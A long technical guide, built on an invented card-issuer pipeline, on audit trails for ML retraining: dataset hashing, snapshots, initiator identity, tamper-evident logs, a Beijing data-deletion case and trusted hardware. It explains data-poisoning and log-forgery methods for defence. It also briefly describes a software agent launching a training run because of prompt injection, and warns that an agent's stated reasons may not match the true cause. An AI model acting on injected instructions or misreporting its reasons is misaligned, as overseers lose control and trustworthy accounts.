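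Reusing old digests is dangerous if the pipeline relies on modification dates to decide which files have changed. In the ByteDance case, the former intern's colleagues allege that a script restored the dates on altered files. If so, a pipeline that relied on those dates would have skipped the altered files. Reuse is safer when the storage prevents overwriting, and a full weekly hash would take the issuer only 17 minutes.

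### Where the digest and the data come apart

A digest is computed from the bytes that encode the payments and labels, so it can change even when the payments and labels stay the same. A careless hashing method can also give different payments the same digest.

Row order is the most common problem. A database that splits a query among several machines may return the rows in a different order each time. Solar Forecast Arbiter's *solarforecastarbiter.utils.sha256_pandas_object_hash*, the documentation for a function that hashes tables, warns that the function does not sort them, so the same data in a different order have a different hash. The issuer can sort the rows by transaction number before writing the snapshot.

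Hashing each row and combining the digests with XOR gives a result that does not depend on row order, but it can miss inserted rows. Two equal values cancel out under XOR, so someone could insert the same false payment twice without changing the result.

File formats can also give the same data different hashes. A gzip file can contain the time of compression, and two versions of a library may write the same table differently. Kamu's *002 logical data hashes*, a design note for a data-management tool, proposes a physical digest of the file and a logical digest of the table's contents. According to the note, maintaining both adds a lot of complexity, and equal logical hashes do not guarantee that nobody tampered with the file. For an audit trail, the physical digest is normally enough if the team keeps the original file and never recompresses it.

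A team that computes its own logical hash must mark where each field ends. If a program simply joins the fields, payment 17 with label 3 and payment 1 with label 73 both become "173" and have the same digest.

A saved database query can't replace a snapshot, because rerunning it returns the current labels rather than the ones used in training. Even a single run can mix data from different moments if it takes 40 minutes and other systems keep updating the table. Querying a fixed version of the table avoids both problems.

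Streaming data has no finished file to hash, so the pipeline can cut the stream into segments, for example one every five minutes, and save and hash each segment before training uses it. The record for each segment should include the sequence numbers of its first and last messages, so that an investigator can spot a missing segment.

Some values are added only when training reads the data. The fraud model might use the number of payments on the same card in the past 24 hours, which the preparation code looks up in another table. If that table is wrong, the model learns from wrong numbers even though the digest of the raw transactions is correct. The issuer should also save and hash the prepared table. At 500 bytes a row, the 81.76 million rows that remain after sampling take up about 41 GB and take about 20 seconds to hash. If two runs on the same raw data have different prepared tables,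 the difference comes from the preparation step or its lookup tables.

Web addresses are the worst case, because strangers control the content. Large image datasets such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M are lists of addresses, and some of the domains on them have expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and put new images at the old addresses, an attack known as split-view poisoning. A hash of the list would not change, because the addresses stay the same. The NSA estimates that buying enough domains for an effective attack would cost about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M.

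The guidance recommends that the curator publish a digest of every item and that the downloader discard any item that doesn't match its digest. This also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized, so the dataset shrinks over time. A company that retrains from such a list should download the items once, keep them, and hash its own copy. The guidance notes that pages a crawler collects directly have no curated original to hash.

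### Why the digest in MLflow is not security evidence

Many teams already have a dataset digest in their experiment tracker. MLflow, a popular open-source tracker, computes one automatically for each dataset, and its documentation calls it a "unique hash/fingerprint". The way the program loaded the data determines how much of the data the digest covers.

MLflow's source code limits the hash of a Hugging Face dataset to 10,000 rows. If the issuer loaded its 4 billion rows in that format and someone changed 3,000 labels at random, the chance that the hashed rows included any of the changed labels would be below 1%. For evaluation datasets, MLflow 3.3.1 applies MD5, an older hash function, to rows from the beginning and end of the table, so edits in the middle of a long table do not change the hash.

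The issuer would probably process 2 TB with Apache Spark, which spreads work over many machines. In that case, MLflow applies MD5 to a number that Spark computes from the query plan (the list of steps that a query will carry out), not to the rows themselves. According to a comment in the code, this is much more efficient than hashing the records. Apache Spark's *pyspark.sql.DataFrame.semanticHash* confirms that the number describes the plan and gives an example in which two queries with different column names have the same value. The issuer's nightly query could therefore have the same digest on Monday and Friday, even if customers had disputed thousands of payments in between.

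The digest is also short. The source code of MLflow recommends eight characters and at most ten, and an example in the documentation from MLflow has the digest "2a1e42c4" for a table of 4,898 rows. Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, so there are *N* = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Among *n* different datasets, the probability that at least two share a digest by accident is approximately

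1 − e^(−*n*²/2*N*)

which reaches one half at about 77,000 datasets. The issuer, with one dataset a night, would need more than 200 years to collect that many. A company with 200 nightly pipelines would get there in 13 months.

Deliberate matches are a more serious problem. An attacker can keep altering a harmless field in a poisoned dataset, such as the spelling of a merchant's name, until the digest matches the one on record. This takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or 72 minutes at a million tries per second. With a full SHA-256 digest, it would take about 10⁷⁷ tries, which no computer could ever perform. Keeping all 32 characters of an MD5 digest would not fully solve the problem, because researchers have been able to create two different files with the same MD5 digest since 2004.

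An insider with access to the training code can bypass the hashing. If the caller supplies a digest, MLflow uses it without calculating its own, so one line of code can attach the previous night's digest to the current data.

The short digest is adequate for telling datasets apart on a screen. Apache Hamilton's fingerprints, which help a pipeline avoid repeating work, involve a similar compromise. According to *Source code for hamilton.caching.fingerprinting*, they are stable within one environment but not across installations with different backends, so two investigators could compute different fingerprints from identical data. A team can keep using these values as labels, but it should also compute its own full SHA-256 digest of all the data and put that in the retraining record.

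MLflow also records the version number of tables in the Delta format, which keeps numbered versions. This number is often more useful to an investigator than MLflow's digest. The team should supply it explicitly. If the program reads the table and later registers the dataset without giving a version, MLflow looks up the latest version at that moment, which may be newer than the one the program read.

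### Unchanged data can still be poisoned

A matching digest proves that the data have not changed since someone hashed them, but they may have been poisoned before then. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false statements just before a copy is made and let the volunteer editors remove them afterwards. Everyone who downloads that copy would find that its digest is correct. The NSA cites an analysis which found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

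The same applies to the 3,000 labels that someone may have changed before run 395 of the invented pipeline. The job would hash the false labels that night, and every later check of the snapshot would succeed. But the snapshot would also preserve the false labels, so an investigator could compare the labels for runs 394, 395 and 396 and see that 3,000 of them changed and then changed back the next morning.

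This comparison needs the data themselves. If the issuer had deleted the snapshots, the investigator would know at most which chunks had changed.

### Keeping the snapshots

Keeping a full copy of the data for every run is simple but expensive. Runs 380 to 412 would need 33 copies of 2 TB, or 66 TB. If the storage system keeps unchanged data only once, the same history takes 2 TB plus 20 GB for each of the 32 later nights, or about 2.6 TB, not counting corrections to old labels. Four kinds of tool can do this if the files are suitable.

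| Method | How it keeps old data | What the record should contain | What can delete the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object versioning in cloud storage | Keeps the old version when a program overwrites or deletes a file | The version ID of every file | Expiry rules, or anyone allowed to delete versions |
| DVC (Data Version Control) | Stores each distinct file once under its MD5 digest, with small pointer files in Git | The Git commit | DVC's clean-up command |
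| lakeFS | Adds Git-like commits and branches to cloud storage without copying unchanged files | The commit ID | Garbage-collection rules |
| Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg | Write new files for changed rows and list the files in each version of a table | The table version or snapshot ID | Scheduled clean-up jobs |

Object versioning requires the least new software, but it tracks each file separately, so the pipeline must record which version of each file a run used. DVC is convenient for a small team that already uses Git and stores its datasets as ordinary files. lakeFS suits an organisation that wants one commit to cover many tables and files. The card issuer's transactions are already in tables that other systems update, so Delta Lake or Iceberg would probably be the easiest choice.

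Small edits can take up a lot of space in these table formats. If the issuer's tables are stored in 128 MB files, three thousand scattered label changes would touch about 2,700 of them. Rewriting each of those files in full would add roughly 350 GB in a single night. Newer versions of both formats can avoid most of this extra storage by recording changes to individual rows separately. Keeping the labels in their own table also avoids most of it.

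By default, Delta Lake's `VACUUM` command deletes files that have been unused for more than seven days. At run 412, the issuer would need data from run 380, 32 days earlier, and a routine clean-up would already have removed some of it. The retention period should be set in advance to exceed the longest time that a fault could plausibly go unnoticed, which for card fraud includes the weeks that customers take to dispute a charge.

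A version number helps an investigator find the data, but an administrator may be able to replace the files without changing the version number. The retraining record therefore needs both the version number and the SHA-256 digest. Chunk digests also help if privacy law obliges the issuer to delete a customer's payments from old snapshots. The altered chunks no longer match their digests, but an investigator can still verify the others.

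## Recording who or what started the run and who changed the data

From the snapshots for runs 394 to 396, an investigator could see that 3,000 labels changed for one night, but not who changed them. The initiator field for run 395 would not help, because it contains only the nightly schedule. The trail therefore needs to link each run to whoever caused it to start and, separately, each row of training data to whoever wrote, relabelled or deleted it. Someone who poisons the data doesn't need to start a run, because the schedule will start one at 02:00.

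### Four kinds of initiator

What the record should contain depends on the kind of initiator.

| Initiator | What to record | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Personal account, sign-in method, machine, full command with any changed settings, reason | Did an engineer use settings that nobody had reviewed? |
| Schedule | Name and version, last editor, date of the edit, planned and actual start times | Did someone move the start to a time when the tables held bad data? |
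| Monitoring rule | Rule version, last editor, date of the edit, measured value, limit, the data behind the measurement | Did quality really fall, or did someone change the limit? |
| Software agent | Identifier of the individual agent, its model and version, its task, and who assigned the task | Did anyone ask for this run? |

When a schedule starts a run, the investigator needs the name of the person who last edited the schedule, so that they can question that person. The record for run 397 lists employee 20417, who edited the schedule on 3 August. The team should also keep the previous version of the schedule, so that the investigator can check whether the edit only corrected a typing error. If an engineer presses "run now" on a scheduled job, the record should list the engineer as the initiator.

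A monitoring rule is easier to manipulate. Suppose a rule starts a run whenever recall over the past week drops below 90%. An insider who raises the limit to 95% gets a new run at almost every check. An outsider can also trigger the rule by making fraudulent payments that the model misses, and the new model then trains on the payments the outsider has supplied. In both cases the rule is the initiator, and the investigator needs the limit and the measured values to see why it fired.

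### When every job runs under one account

In the invented pipeline, the shared account `svc-retrain` hides who asked for a run. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the same problem on SageMaker, its machine-learning platform. According to *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity*, the CloudTrail audit log identifies only the role (a set of permissions) that a user's session has taken on. *Now track user identity for API calls from Amazon SageMaker Studio* (2022) notes that administrators frequently set up one shared role for a data-science team whose members need similar access.

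The first remedy is to have each engineer sign in with a personal account, preferably with a hardware key, and to keep the password of `svc-retrain` from everyone. To start an extra run, an engineer sends a request to the pipeline service, which checks her identity, records it and starts the job. However, the job still identifies itself to databases only as `svc-retrain`.

A token can carry her identity to them. A token is a digital pass that a program presents instead of a password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program can trade one token for another that still identifies the original user. In the invented pipeline, the exchange would work as follows:

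1. The engineer signs in and receives a token that identifies her.
2. She asks the pipeline service for a run and passes her token to it.
3. The pipeline service sends her token and its own to the identity server.
4. The identity server checks both and issues a new token, with the engineer as the subject and the pipeline service as the actor.
5. The training job repeats the exchange to get a token for the payment tables.

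The last token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.card-issuer.example",
  "aud": "https://payment-tables.card-issuer.example",
  "exp": 1789398300,
  "sub": "employee-20933",
  "act": {
    "sub": "training-job",
    "act": {
      "sub": "pipeline-service"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the program now using the token, and the nested one identifies the program before it. The "exp" value means the token expires at 15:05 UTC on 14 September 2026. The database can log the engineer and both programs. The standard requires the database to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access, so the nested claim is useful mainly as a record of who acted earlier.

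The standard makes the actor's token optional. If the pipeline service sends only the engineer's token, it can receive a new token that makes the service indistinguishable from her, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The database log would then attribute a fault in the service to her. An audit trail needs delegation, in which the user and the program keep separate identities. The identity server might not issue tokens with both identities, so the team must configure it to do so and check the resulting log entries.

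Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires, so short lifetimes are safer. One example in the standard lasts a minute. Training can take hours, but a job that copies its snapshot at the start may not need the token again. The platform can also keep a user's identity attached to a job after she signs out. AWS (2025) introduced this for SageMaker jobs lasting up to 90 days, and AWS's *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio* gives a default of seven days. An engineer could leave the company while her job is still running, so administrators should check for such sessions when they close an account.

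Nobody signs in to start a scheduled run, so the schedule should have its own identity and be the subject of the token. If it used the credentials of the engineer who set it up, every nightly run would be recorded as hers, even after she had moved to another team.

Cloud logs can record the original user in a separate field. On AWS, a person who takes on a shared role can supply a *source identity*, a short string such as a username. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change the string during the session and that it persists if the session takes on another role. SageMaker training jobs inherit the string, so it also appears in the log when a job reads data from other AWS services.

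However, SageMaker Studio Classic's shared workspaces do not pass the string on, and CloudTrail does not capture it when an AWS service acts on behalf of a company's user. AWS does not control the string's content, so if the company's settings allow any value, an engineer can enter a colleague's username and the log will record it. An administrator can prevent this with a policy that accepts only the caller's own username.

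A newer AWS method, trusted identity propagation, takes the user's identity from the company's directory. Each log entry then contains both the shared role and an "onBehalfOf" element with the user's ID. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation* (2025) gives examples of what administrators can trace this way, including who trained a model. The sample ID is a 36-character code rather than a name, so the company must keep a person's directory entry after they leave to be able to identify them.

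The last remedy is approval by a second person, which makes it harder for one insider, or a thief with one stolen password, to act alone. It suits manual runs and bulk label changes. Approving each run is impractical when runs start automatically at 02:00 every night, so the second person should instead approve changes to the schedule, the monitoring rule and the code. The log should record what the approver saw, since an engineer could otherwise get approval for one configuration and run another. Approval is weaker evidence if the approver accepts every request within seconds, a pattern that would be visible in the timestamps.

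### The user field in experiment trackers

An experiment tracker usually shows a username beside each run, but the tracker may not have checked it. Login is an optional, experimental feature in MLflow, and without it the server cannot check who is calling. By default, the MLflow client fills in the user tag with the login name on its machine, which Python takes from an environment variable such as `LOGNAME` if one is set. An engineer can therefore put a colleague's name on a run by changing one variable. MLflow's plugins can also override the automatic tags. The field may also be empty. In *No Default logging of system tags*, a user called ElisonSherton reported that runs created through a lower-level interface lacked the automatic tags.

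Requiring users to log in doesn't guarantee that the server checks the user tag against the authenticated account. A team can test this by signing in as one test user, setting `LOGNAME` to another and starting a run. Some installations do link the two, such as the one described in Alauda's vendor guide *Using the MLflow Python SDK with Authentication and RBAC*, where a proxy authenticates every caller and the server records each run under that caller.

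Neptune's *System namespace* defines a run's owner as the account that created it. This is better evidence than a name from the client's machine, though a shared account would still not show which person started the run. Databricks' *Add context to traces* covers MLflow traces, which record the steps of an application rather than training runs. In its example, the application's own code supplies the user's name and stores it as metadata, which nobody can edit after the trace is logged, even if the name is false.

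Security flaws in the tracker can also make its records unreliable, even when login is enabled. OSV's *MLflow*, a vulnerability database entry, reports that in versions up to 3.9.0, people who had not logged in could still submit or cancel jobs and insert false trace data on certain servers with login enabled. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-8147* describes a flaw in versions before 3.14.0 that let any logged-in user alter or delete other people's traces. A team should keep its tracker up to date but still take the initiator's identity from the system that authenticated the caller, using the run identifier to link that identity to the tracker's record.

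### Software agents that launch runs

A software agent built on a language model can choose settings, edit training code and start a run as part of a broader task. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its main internal research platform. If all the agents on such a platform shared one account, investigators could not tell from a log entry which agent had started a run. Each running agent therefore needs its own identifier, even if thousands use the same model.

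The agent also needs its own credentials. An engineer may run a coding agent on her laptop, where it can use her saved login. If the agent starts a training job while she is in a meeting, the log shows that she started it. This is impersonation again, although nobody set it up deliberately. With delegation, the log would show the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor.

Even then, the investigator wouldn't know whether the engineer had wanted the run. She may have asked the agent only to "improve recall on online payments". The agent may have retrained the model to meet that request, or because it followed instructions an attacker had hidden in a document it read (prompt injection). The record should include the task as she wrote it, a log of the documents and tools the agent used, and the exact call that started the run. TechTarget also recommends logging tool calls and handoffs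 between AI tools. The agent's explanation for starting the run is worth keeping too, but it is generated text and may not match the actual cause.

Recording handoffs between agents and services is the least settled part of tracing who started a run. A planning agent may give work to a coding agent, which calls a service that starts the training job, and each step may involve a token exchange. RFC 8693 permits nested actors in a token but does not require every identity server to preserve them, so the log may omit the earliest actors in the chain.

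Engineers are still working on a common method for representing such delegation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that current specifications have no consistent way to represent it or to classify types of actor. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six profiles for preserving and checking the chain, which differ in how much of it each recipient can see. Both are drafts that expire before the end of 2026 unless renewed, so a team should not assume that products from different vendors will pass the chain on correctly. Its own pipeline service can write the whole chain into the retraining record and refuse to start a run if no person or team is responsible for the first agent.

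### A separate log of changes to the data

To trace the 3,000 labels, the invented card issuer needs a second log, with an entry for every write, label change and deletion in the tables that training reads. A *contributor* is a person, supplier or system that wrote or labelled part of the training data. For run 395, the two chains might look like this:

```
WHO STARTED RUN 395 (invented example)
  run_started        2026-09-12 02:00 UTC
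  initiator          schedule "nightly-retrain", version 12
  schedule_editor    employee 20417, on 2026-08-03
  service_account    svc-retrain
  labels_read        labels table, version 8841

WHO CHANGED THE LABELS
  time               2026-09-11 15:22 UTC
  new_version        labels table, version 8841
  change             3,000 rows, "fraud" to "legitimate"
  old_and_new_rows   label-changes/8841
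  service_account    svc-disputes
  on_behalf_of       employee 30652
  sign_in            password and phone code
  tool               bulk-edit page
  reason             "duplicate disputes"
```

Both chains include version 8841 of the labels table. Employee 20417 appears in the first chain but had nothing to do with the labels. Without the second chain, the investigator would have only that employee to question.

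The service-account problem also affects records of data changes. Dispute staff work in a web application that writes to the database as `svc-disputes`, so the application must pass on the signed-in employee's identity. The database also needs its own log, because an administrator can edit a table without going through the application. If the database log contains a write that the application log lacks, someone has bypassed the application.

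The volume of log entries is manageable. The invented snapshot contains 2 million frauds over about 100 days, or about 20,000 a day. If each fraud produces one label change and each log entry takes 300 bytes, the log grows by about 6 MB a day.

Some contributors have no account at the company. For example, a merchant's payment may arrive through a payment processor, and an import job writes it to the table as a row. The entry for that import should include the supplier, the name and digest of the file it sent, and the batch number. Each row should also keep the batch number, so that the team can find all of a merchant's payments if they later turn out to be false. 世界新聞網's *中國國安部警惕AI「數據投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* reports that China's Ministry of State Security also told AI operators in April 2026 to check the sources of their training data and make them traceable.

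The audit trail should distinguish suppliers who work inside the company's systems from its employees. AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025), draft documentation for its European cloud, describes a log field called "invokedByDelegate" that marks actions by outside product providers with temporary access. If a labelling company used one account for all its workers, they would still appear as a single contributor, so the contract should require the labelling company to keep its own log of who labelled what.

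A log of changes cannot show a label that someone should have changed but didn't. Suppose an employee in the disputes team closes valid fraud claims without marking the payments as fraud. The labels stay the same, so the database logs nothing, and the model learns to treat those payments as legitimate. The application should therefore record every decision on a claim and who made it, including decisions to leave the label unchanged.

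The entry for a deletion should list the deleted rows or files and where a copy is kept. If a customer has a legal right to deletion, the entry can record the row numbers and the legal reason without the payment details.

### The deletion of 89 TB in Beijing

A criminal case in Beijing involved a deletion of this kind. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) calls it the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. China's Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecuting authority, publicised the case on 4 August 2026.

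星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes an engineer surnamed Wang who worked in a technology company's AI short-drama department. Between 23 July and 5 August 2024, the department sent three notices telling staff to move their files from server cluster A to cluster B, after which the department would lose its right to use cluster A. Wang replied that he had received the notices.

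On the afternoon of 3 September, Wang signed in to cluster A with his old username and password. He searched for his department's folder and found nothing. He then tried to list the AI games department's files on the same server, but the system was slow to respond. Wang entered a command with the highest administrator privileges to delete everything in the directory, and left work.

The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed a problem and stopped it. By then it had deleted 89 TB, including years of training material and models the company had developed for generating 3D objects from text and for rendering images. If the rate was steady, the command deleted about 5.2 TB an hour, so an alert set to trigger after the first terabyte would have gone off within 12 minutes.

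The old login should have stopped working when the department lost its right to use the cluster. The notices help to show that Wang knew he should no longer use the cluster, but they did not close his account. An audit trail should include the dates each person's access begins and ends, and administrators should compare those dates with the accounts that still work.

A server log could show that a particular account signed in that afternoon and ran the command. On a typical Linux server, it would link the command to Wang's account if he had signed in as himself and then requested administrator rights. Linking the account to a person takes other evidence, such as a hardware key, the laptop's address or a record of who was in the office. Who ran the command does not appear to have been disputed here, because Wang's defence was that he had deleted the files believing nobody needed them.

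The log would contain the same command whether Wang was careless or had another motive, so prosecutors relied on his messages. 星島頭條 reports that before the deletion, Wang had agreed to secretly use the company's computing power to run models for an acquaintance in the same field. More than a month afterwards, he wrote to the acquaintance that the training had not helped much, that his next job might not offer such large computing resources, and that he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model, though this took some inference because the quoted message does not mention the deleted files.

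The court convicted Wang of damaging a computer information system and sentenced him in March 2026 to five years and ten months in prison. It also ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026) reports that a higher court rejected his appeal on 26 June.

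## Protecting the record against alteration and false entries

Wang could delete 89 TB because his old login still worked and let him run commands as an administrator. Someone with administrator access to a log server could delete the entries that identify him or replace his name with a colleague's.

A record can also be false from the start. In the invented pipeline, an engineer could train on altered labels and enter the digest of the unaltered ones. Later checks would succeed because nobody would have changed the record. Locks and hashes protect a record against later changes, but preventing false entries depends on who writes the record and what the writer can observe.

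### Write-once storage

Write-once storage keeps a file from being deleted or overwritten before a set date. Cloud providers offer it as a setting on ordinary storage. Amazon's S3 has a governance mode, in which staff with a special permission can lift the lock early, and a compliance mode, in which nobody can, including the account's owner. Closing the account still destroys the files, so the card issuer should use compliance mode in a separate account that the pipeline's engineers can't enter.

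The lock protects the old version of a file, but S3 still accepts a new version under the same name. A program that requests the record of run 397 then receives the newest version, which may be false. An investigator must request the original by its version ID or check its digest. The lock also doesn't help if the pipeline never wrote a record.

### A chain of three records

The `previous_record` field links the retraining records into a *hash chain*, which makes changes detectable even on ordinary disks. If *rᵢ* is the rest of record *i* and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the digest of the record is

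*dᵢ* = H(*rᵢ*, *dᵢ*₋₁)

The invented issuer's records for three nights might form this chain:

| Record | Schedule's last editor | `previous_record` field | Digest of this record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 396 | Employee 20417 | 30c9...d514 | 5b0e...c7d2 |
| Run 397 | Employee 20417 | 5b0e...c7d2 | 91ad...4f60 |
| Run 398 | Employee 20417 | 91ad...4f60 | 6e25...b08d |

If someone changes the editor in record 397 to employee 20933, the digest of that record becomes c3f8...127b, but record 398 still contains the original digest, 91ad...4f60. A program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. It can't recover the original editor, so the issuer also needs a backup.

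The culprit can hide the mismatch by writing c3f8...127b into record 398. This changes the digest of record 398 from 6e25...b08d to 0d74...e9a1, and if record 398 is the latest, no mismatch remains in the chain. If there were later records, he would have to update those too, but a computer could do that through run 412 in less than a second. The chain protects record 397 only if someone outside his control has kept a later digest, such as 6e25...b08d.

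### Merkle trees and their two proofs

To check an old entry against the latest digest of a chain, an investigator needs every entry in between. This is easy with one record a night, but the issuer's log of label changes grows by about 20,000 entries a day and would reach 1,048,576 entries in 52 days. At 300 bytes per entry, checking the first one would then mean reading about 315 MB.

A Merkle tree, the structure that can also verify one piece of a dataset, needs far less. For a log of four entries, *a* to *d*, whose digests are *hₐ* to *h_d*, the formula is:

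root = H(H(*hₐ*, *h_b*), H(*h_c*, *h_d*))

An *inclusion proof* shows that the log contains a particular entry. To prove that *c* is in the log, the server supplies *h_d* and the joint hash of *a* and *b*. The investigator hashes *c*, combines the result with *h_d*, then combines that with the joint hash and compares the final hash with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

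A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains all the entries of an older one, in the same order. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the server supplies the joint hash of the four new entries. Combining it with the old root should give the investigator the new root. Proofs for other log sizes can require more hashes, but a proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries never requires more than 21.

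### Why the log's administrator can still rewrite it

An administrator who controls the whole log can change record 397, rebuild the tree and announce a new root. The new inclusion proofs will all be correct, and nobody can request a consistency proof from the old root unless someone outside has kept it. The administrator can also keep two logs, showing one to the auditor and using the other internally.

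An outside *witness* prevents this by storing the last root it approved. Whenever the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof, and the witness signs the root only if the proof is correct. An administrator who has rewritten the log can't produce that proof without breaking the hash function. The witness stores a few dozen bytes and never sees the records, so the issuer could ask its external auditor or another bank to act as the witness.

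One witness might collude with the administrator or lose its key. If investigators accept a root only when two of three witnesses have signed it, the administrator can't maintain two logs as long as all three witnesses are honest. Each log would need two signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

Publishing the root works similarly, if people keep copies and compare them. In the smallest version, an automatic email sends the latest root to someone outside the company each morning. The administrator can still alter the newest records until a copy of a root that covers them exists outside the company. The pipeline should therefore send out a root after finalizing the inputs and before training begins, then another at the end of the run.

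### Where to keep the log in 2026

*Rekor*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, describes a log for signed statements about software, with tools for retrieving entries and requesting inclusion proofs. Sigstore runs a public log, and a company can run its own. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that nobody can hide a signature that the public log has accepted, because anyone can inspect the log.

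Sigstore describes version 1 of Rekor as being in maintenance mode, but the public service will keep using it by default for the foreseeable future. Moving to version 2 requires changes to signing software, as will moving to quantum-resistant signatures, and Sigstore wants to avoid disrupting users until it has to. Version 2 already runs in production for those who choose it, including NVIDIA's AICR project.

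Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that built-in witnessing would follow soon after the release. A team that depends on witnessing should check that the roots it receives have witness signatures. Version 2 stopped returning signed timestamps with its proofs, so the signing program must get one from a separate service, and the audit trail needs to keep it with the record.

| Place | Who could rewrite the log | What the public can see | Main drawback for the card issuer |
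| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-run log | Its administrators, if no outsider has its roots | Nothing, unless the issuer publishes it | Needs outside witnesses |
| Public Rekor | Its operators, if nobody compares roots | Digests, signing identities and times | Reveals when the issuer retrains |
| Ledger service | The provider, if no outsider has its digests | Normally nothing | The provider may close the service |
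| Public blockchain | Whoever controls most of the network's power to add blocks | Everything written to it | Fees and delays |

A ledger service is a database, usually in a provider's cloud, that keeps a hashed history of its changes. Amazon closed its version, QLDB, in July 2025, so customers had to move their records. Microsoft's SQL databases have a ledger feature that can send digests to separate write-once storage, which is convenient for teams that already keep their records there.

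The issuer could write the log's 32-byte root each night to a public blockchain such as Bitcoin. Many independent computers maintain the blockchain, so no administrator could realistically change the root later. However, the network would also accept the root of a false log. A private blockchain is weaker if the issuer owns all its computers, because the issuer's administrators could then rewrite every copy. For one record a night, a log that the issuer runs itself, with two or three outside witnesses, gives most of the benefit with less work.

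### Why a training script should not write its own evidence

Witnesses and locked storage preserve whatever the pipeline submits, including false entries. If the training script writes the record, anyone who can edit the script can falsify the record, just as a caller can give MLflow a false digest. Signing the record doesn't prevent this if the script can use the signing key.

The platform that launches the training job, rather than the job itself, should collect the evidence. In the invented pipeline, the platform would fetch the approved code, give the job a read-only copy of the snapshot, and hash the model file after the job ends. The training script could still report the model's recall, but a separate evaluation job should measure it again on a test set that the training job can't read.

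The signing key should be kept in a *hardware security module*, a device that computes signatures without releasing the key, or in a cloud service that works the same way. The platform has permission to request signatures, but the training job does not. An attacker who breaks into the platform may still request signatures for false entries while he has access, but he can't copy the key and use it later.

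Another approach is to issue a new key for each signature, with a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore does this for people and programs that log in with an existing account. A stolen key soon becomes useless, although an attacker who takes over the account can obtain new keys.

A witnessed log limits the damage if a long-lived key is stolen. The thief can still sign a false record and date it last month, but can add it only after the entries that already exist. The issuer can cancel the key and treat as suspect only the entries added after the earliest plausible time of the theft. The issuer should also compare the log with the platform's list of jobs every day, because a signed record without a matching job may be the first sign of the theft.

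### The SLSA levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of requirements for software builds from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The higher a build's level, the harder it is to forge the statement of where the program came from. Spoczynski and colleagues note that developers have begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data.

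| Build level | Requirement | Applied to the invented pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A statement of how the build took place | The training script may write the record, so forging it is easy |
| 2 | A hosted platform produces and signs the statement | An engineer can't simply type a false record on a laptop |
| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the user's code | An altered training script can't sign a false record or interfere with another run |

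The issuer should aim for level 3. Even at that level, the signed statement can reliably cover only what the platform detects. Level 3 does not require a complete list of inputs, so if the script downloads 3,000 extra rows during training, the statement may omit them. The issuer can prevent this by blocking the job's network access and letting it read only the snapshot. The platform's administrators remain a risk because they can change the program that writes and signs the statement.

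### Trusted hardware and Atlas

A *trusted execution environment* is meant to protect a program from the administrator of the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts and isolates the program's memory. It also computes digests, called measurements, of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key the manufacturer has tied to the chip. An outsider can compare the measurements with those of the approved software.

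Intel's Atlas system uses this hardware for the whole path from data preparation to deployment. Spoczynski and colleagues designed it for companies that hire a cloud provider to train their models and suspect that the provider might poison the data or skip steps. A small program called the attestation client runs beside the pipeline and does the following:

1. It computes a digest of every dataset, model and other file that enters or leaves the pipeline.
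2. It checks the measurements of the hardware, firmware and software before the pipeline starts.
3. It follows changes to the data, weights and settings while the pipeline runs inside the protected environment.
4. It signs a record of the operation with a key generated in that environment.
5. It adds to this record the digest of the signed record for each verified input, which forms a chain back to the original data.
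6. It sends the signed record to an append-only log.

The log, a modified version of Rekor, rejects records without valid signatures and measurements. It also stores the known good digests that Atlas compares files against. Each pipeline or retraining cycle can have its own Merkle tree, which includes the root of the previous tree. An investigator tracing the card issuer's model back through 30 nights could then move from tree to tree instead of searching one large log.

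When a pipeline receives a dataset or model, a verification service first checks who signed its record and whether the digest matches the expected one. It then uses the hardware's measurements to confirm that the approved software performed the recorded steps. Finally, it follows the chain back as far as the company's policy requires. If someone trained run 397 with an altered library, the second check should fail, provided that the measurements covered that library.

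The preliminary overhead of under 8% comes from two fine-tuning tasks, one with a version of the language model BERT and the other with BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. For BERT, writing the signed records took most of the extra time. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues plan fuller measurements. They give no absolute running times, and they base their security analysis on the design, without describing any attempted attacks. The overhead is still plausible, because they cite an earlier study that found less than 10% for models such as Llama 2 on Intel's trusted hardware.

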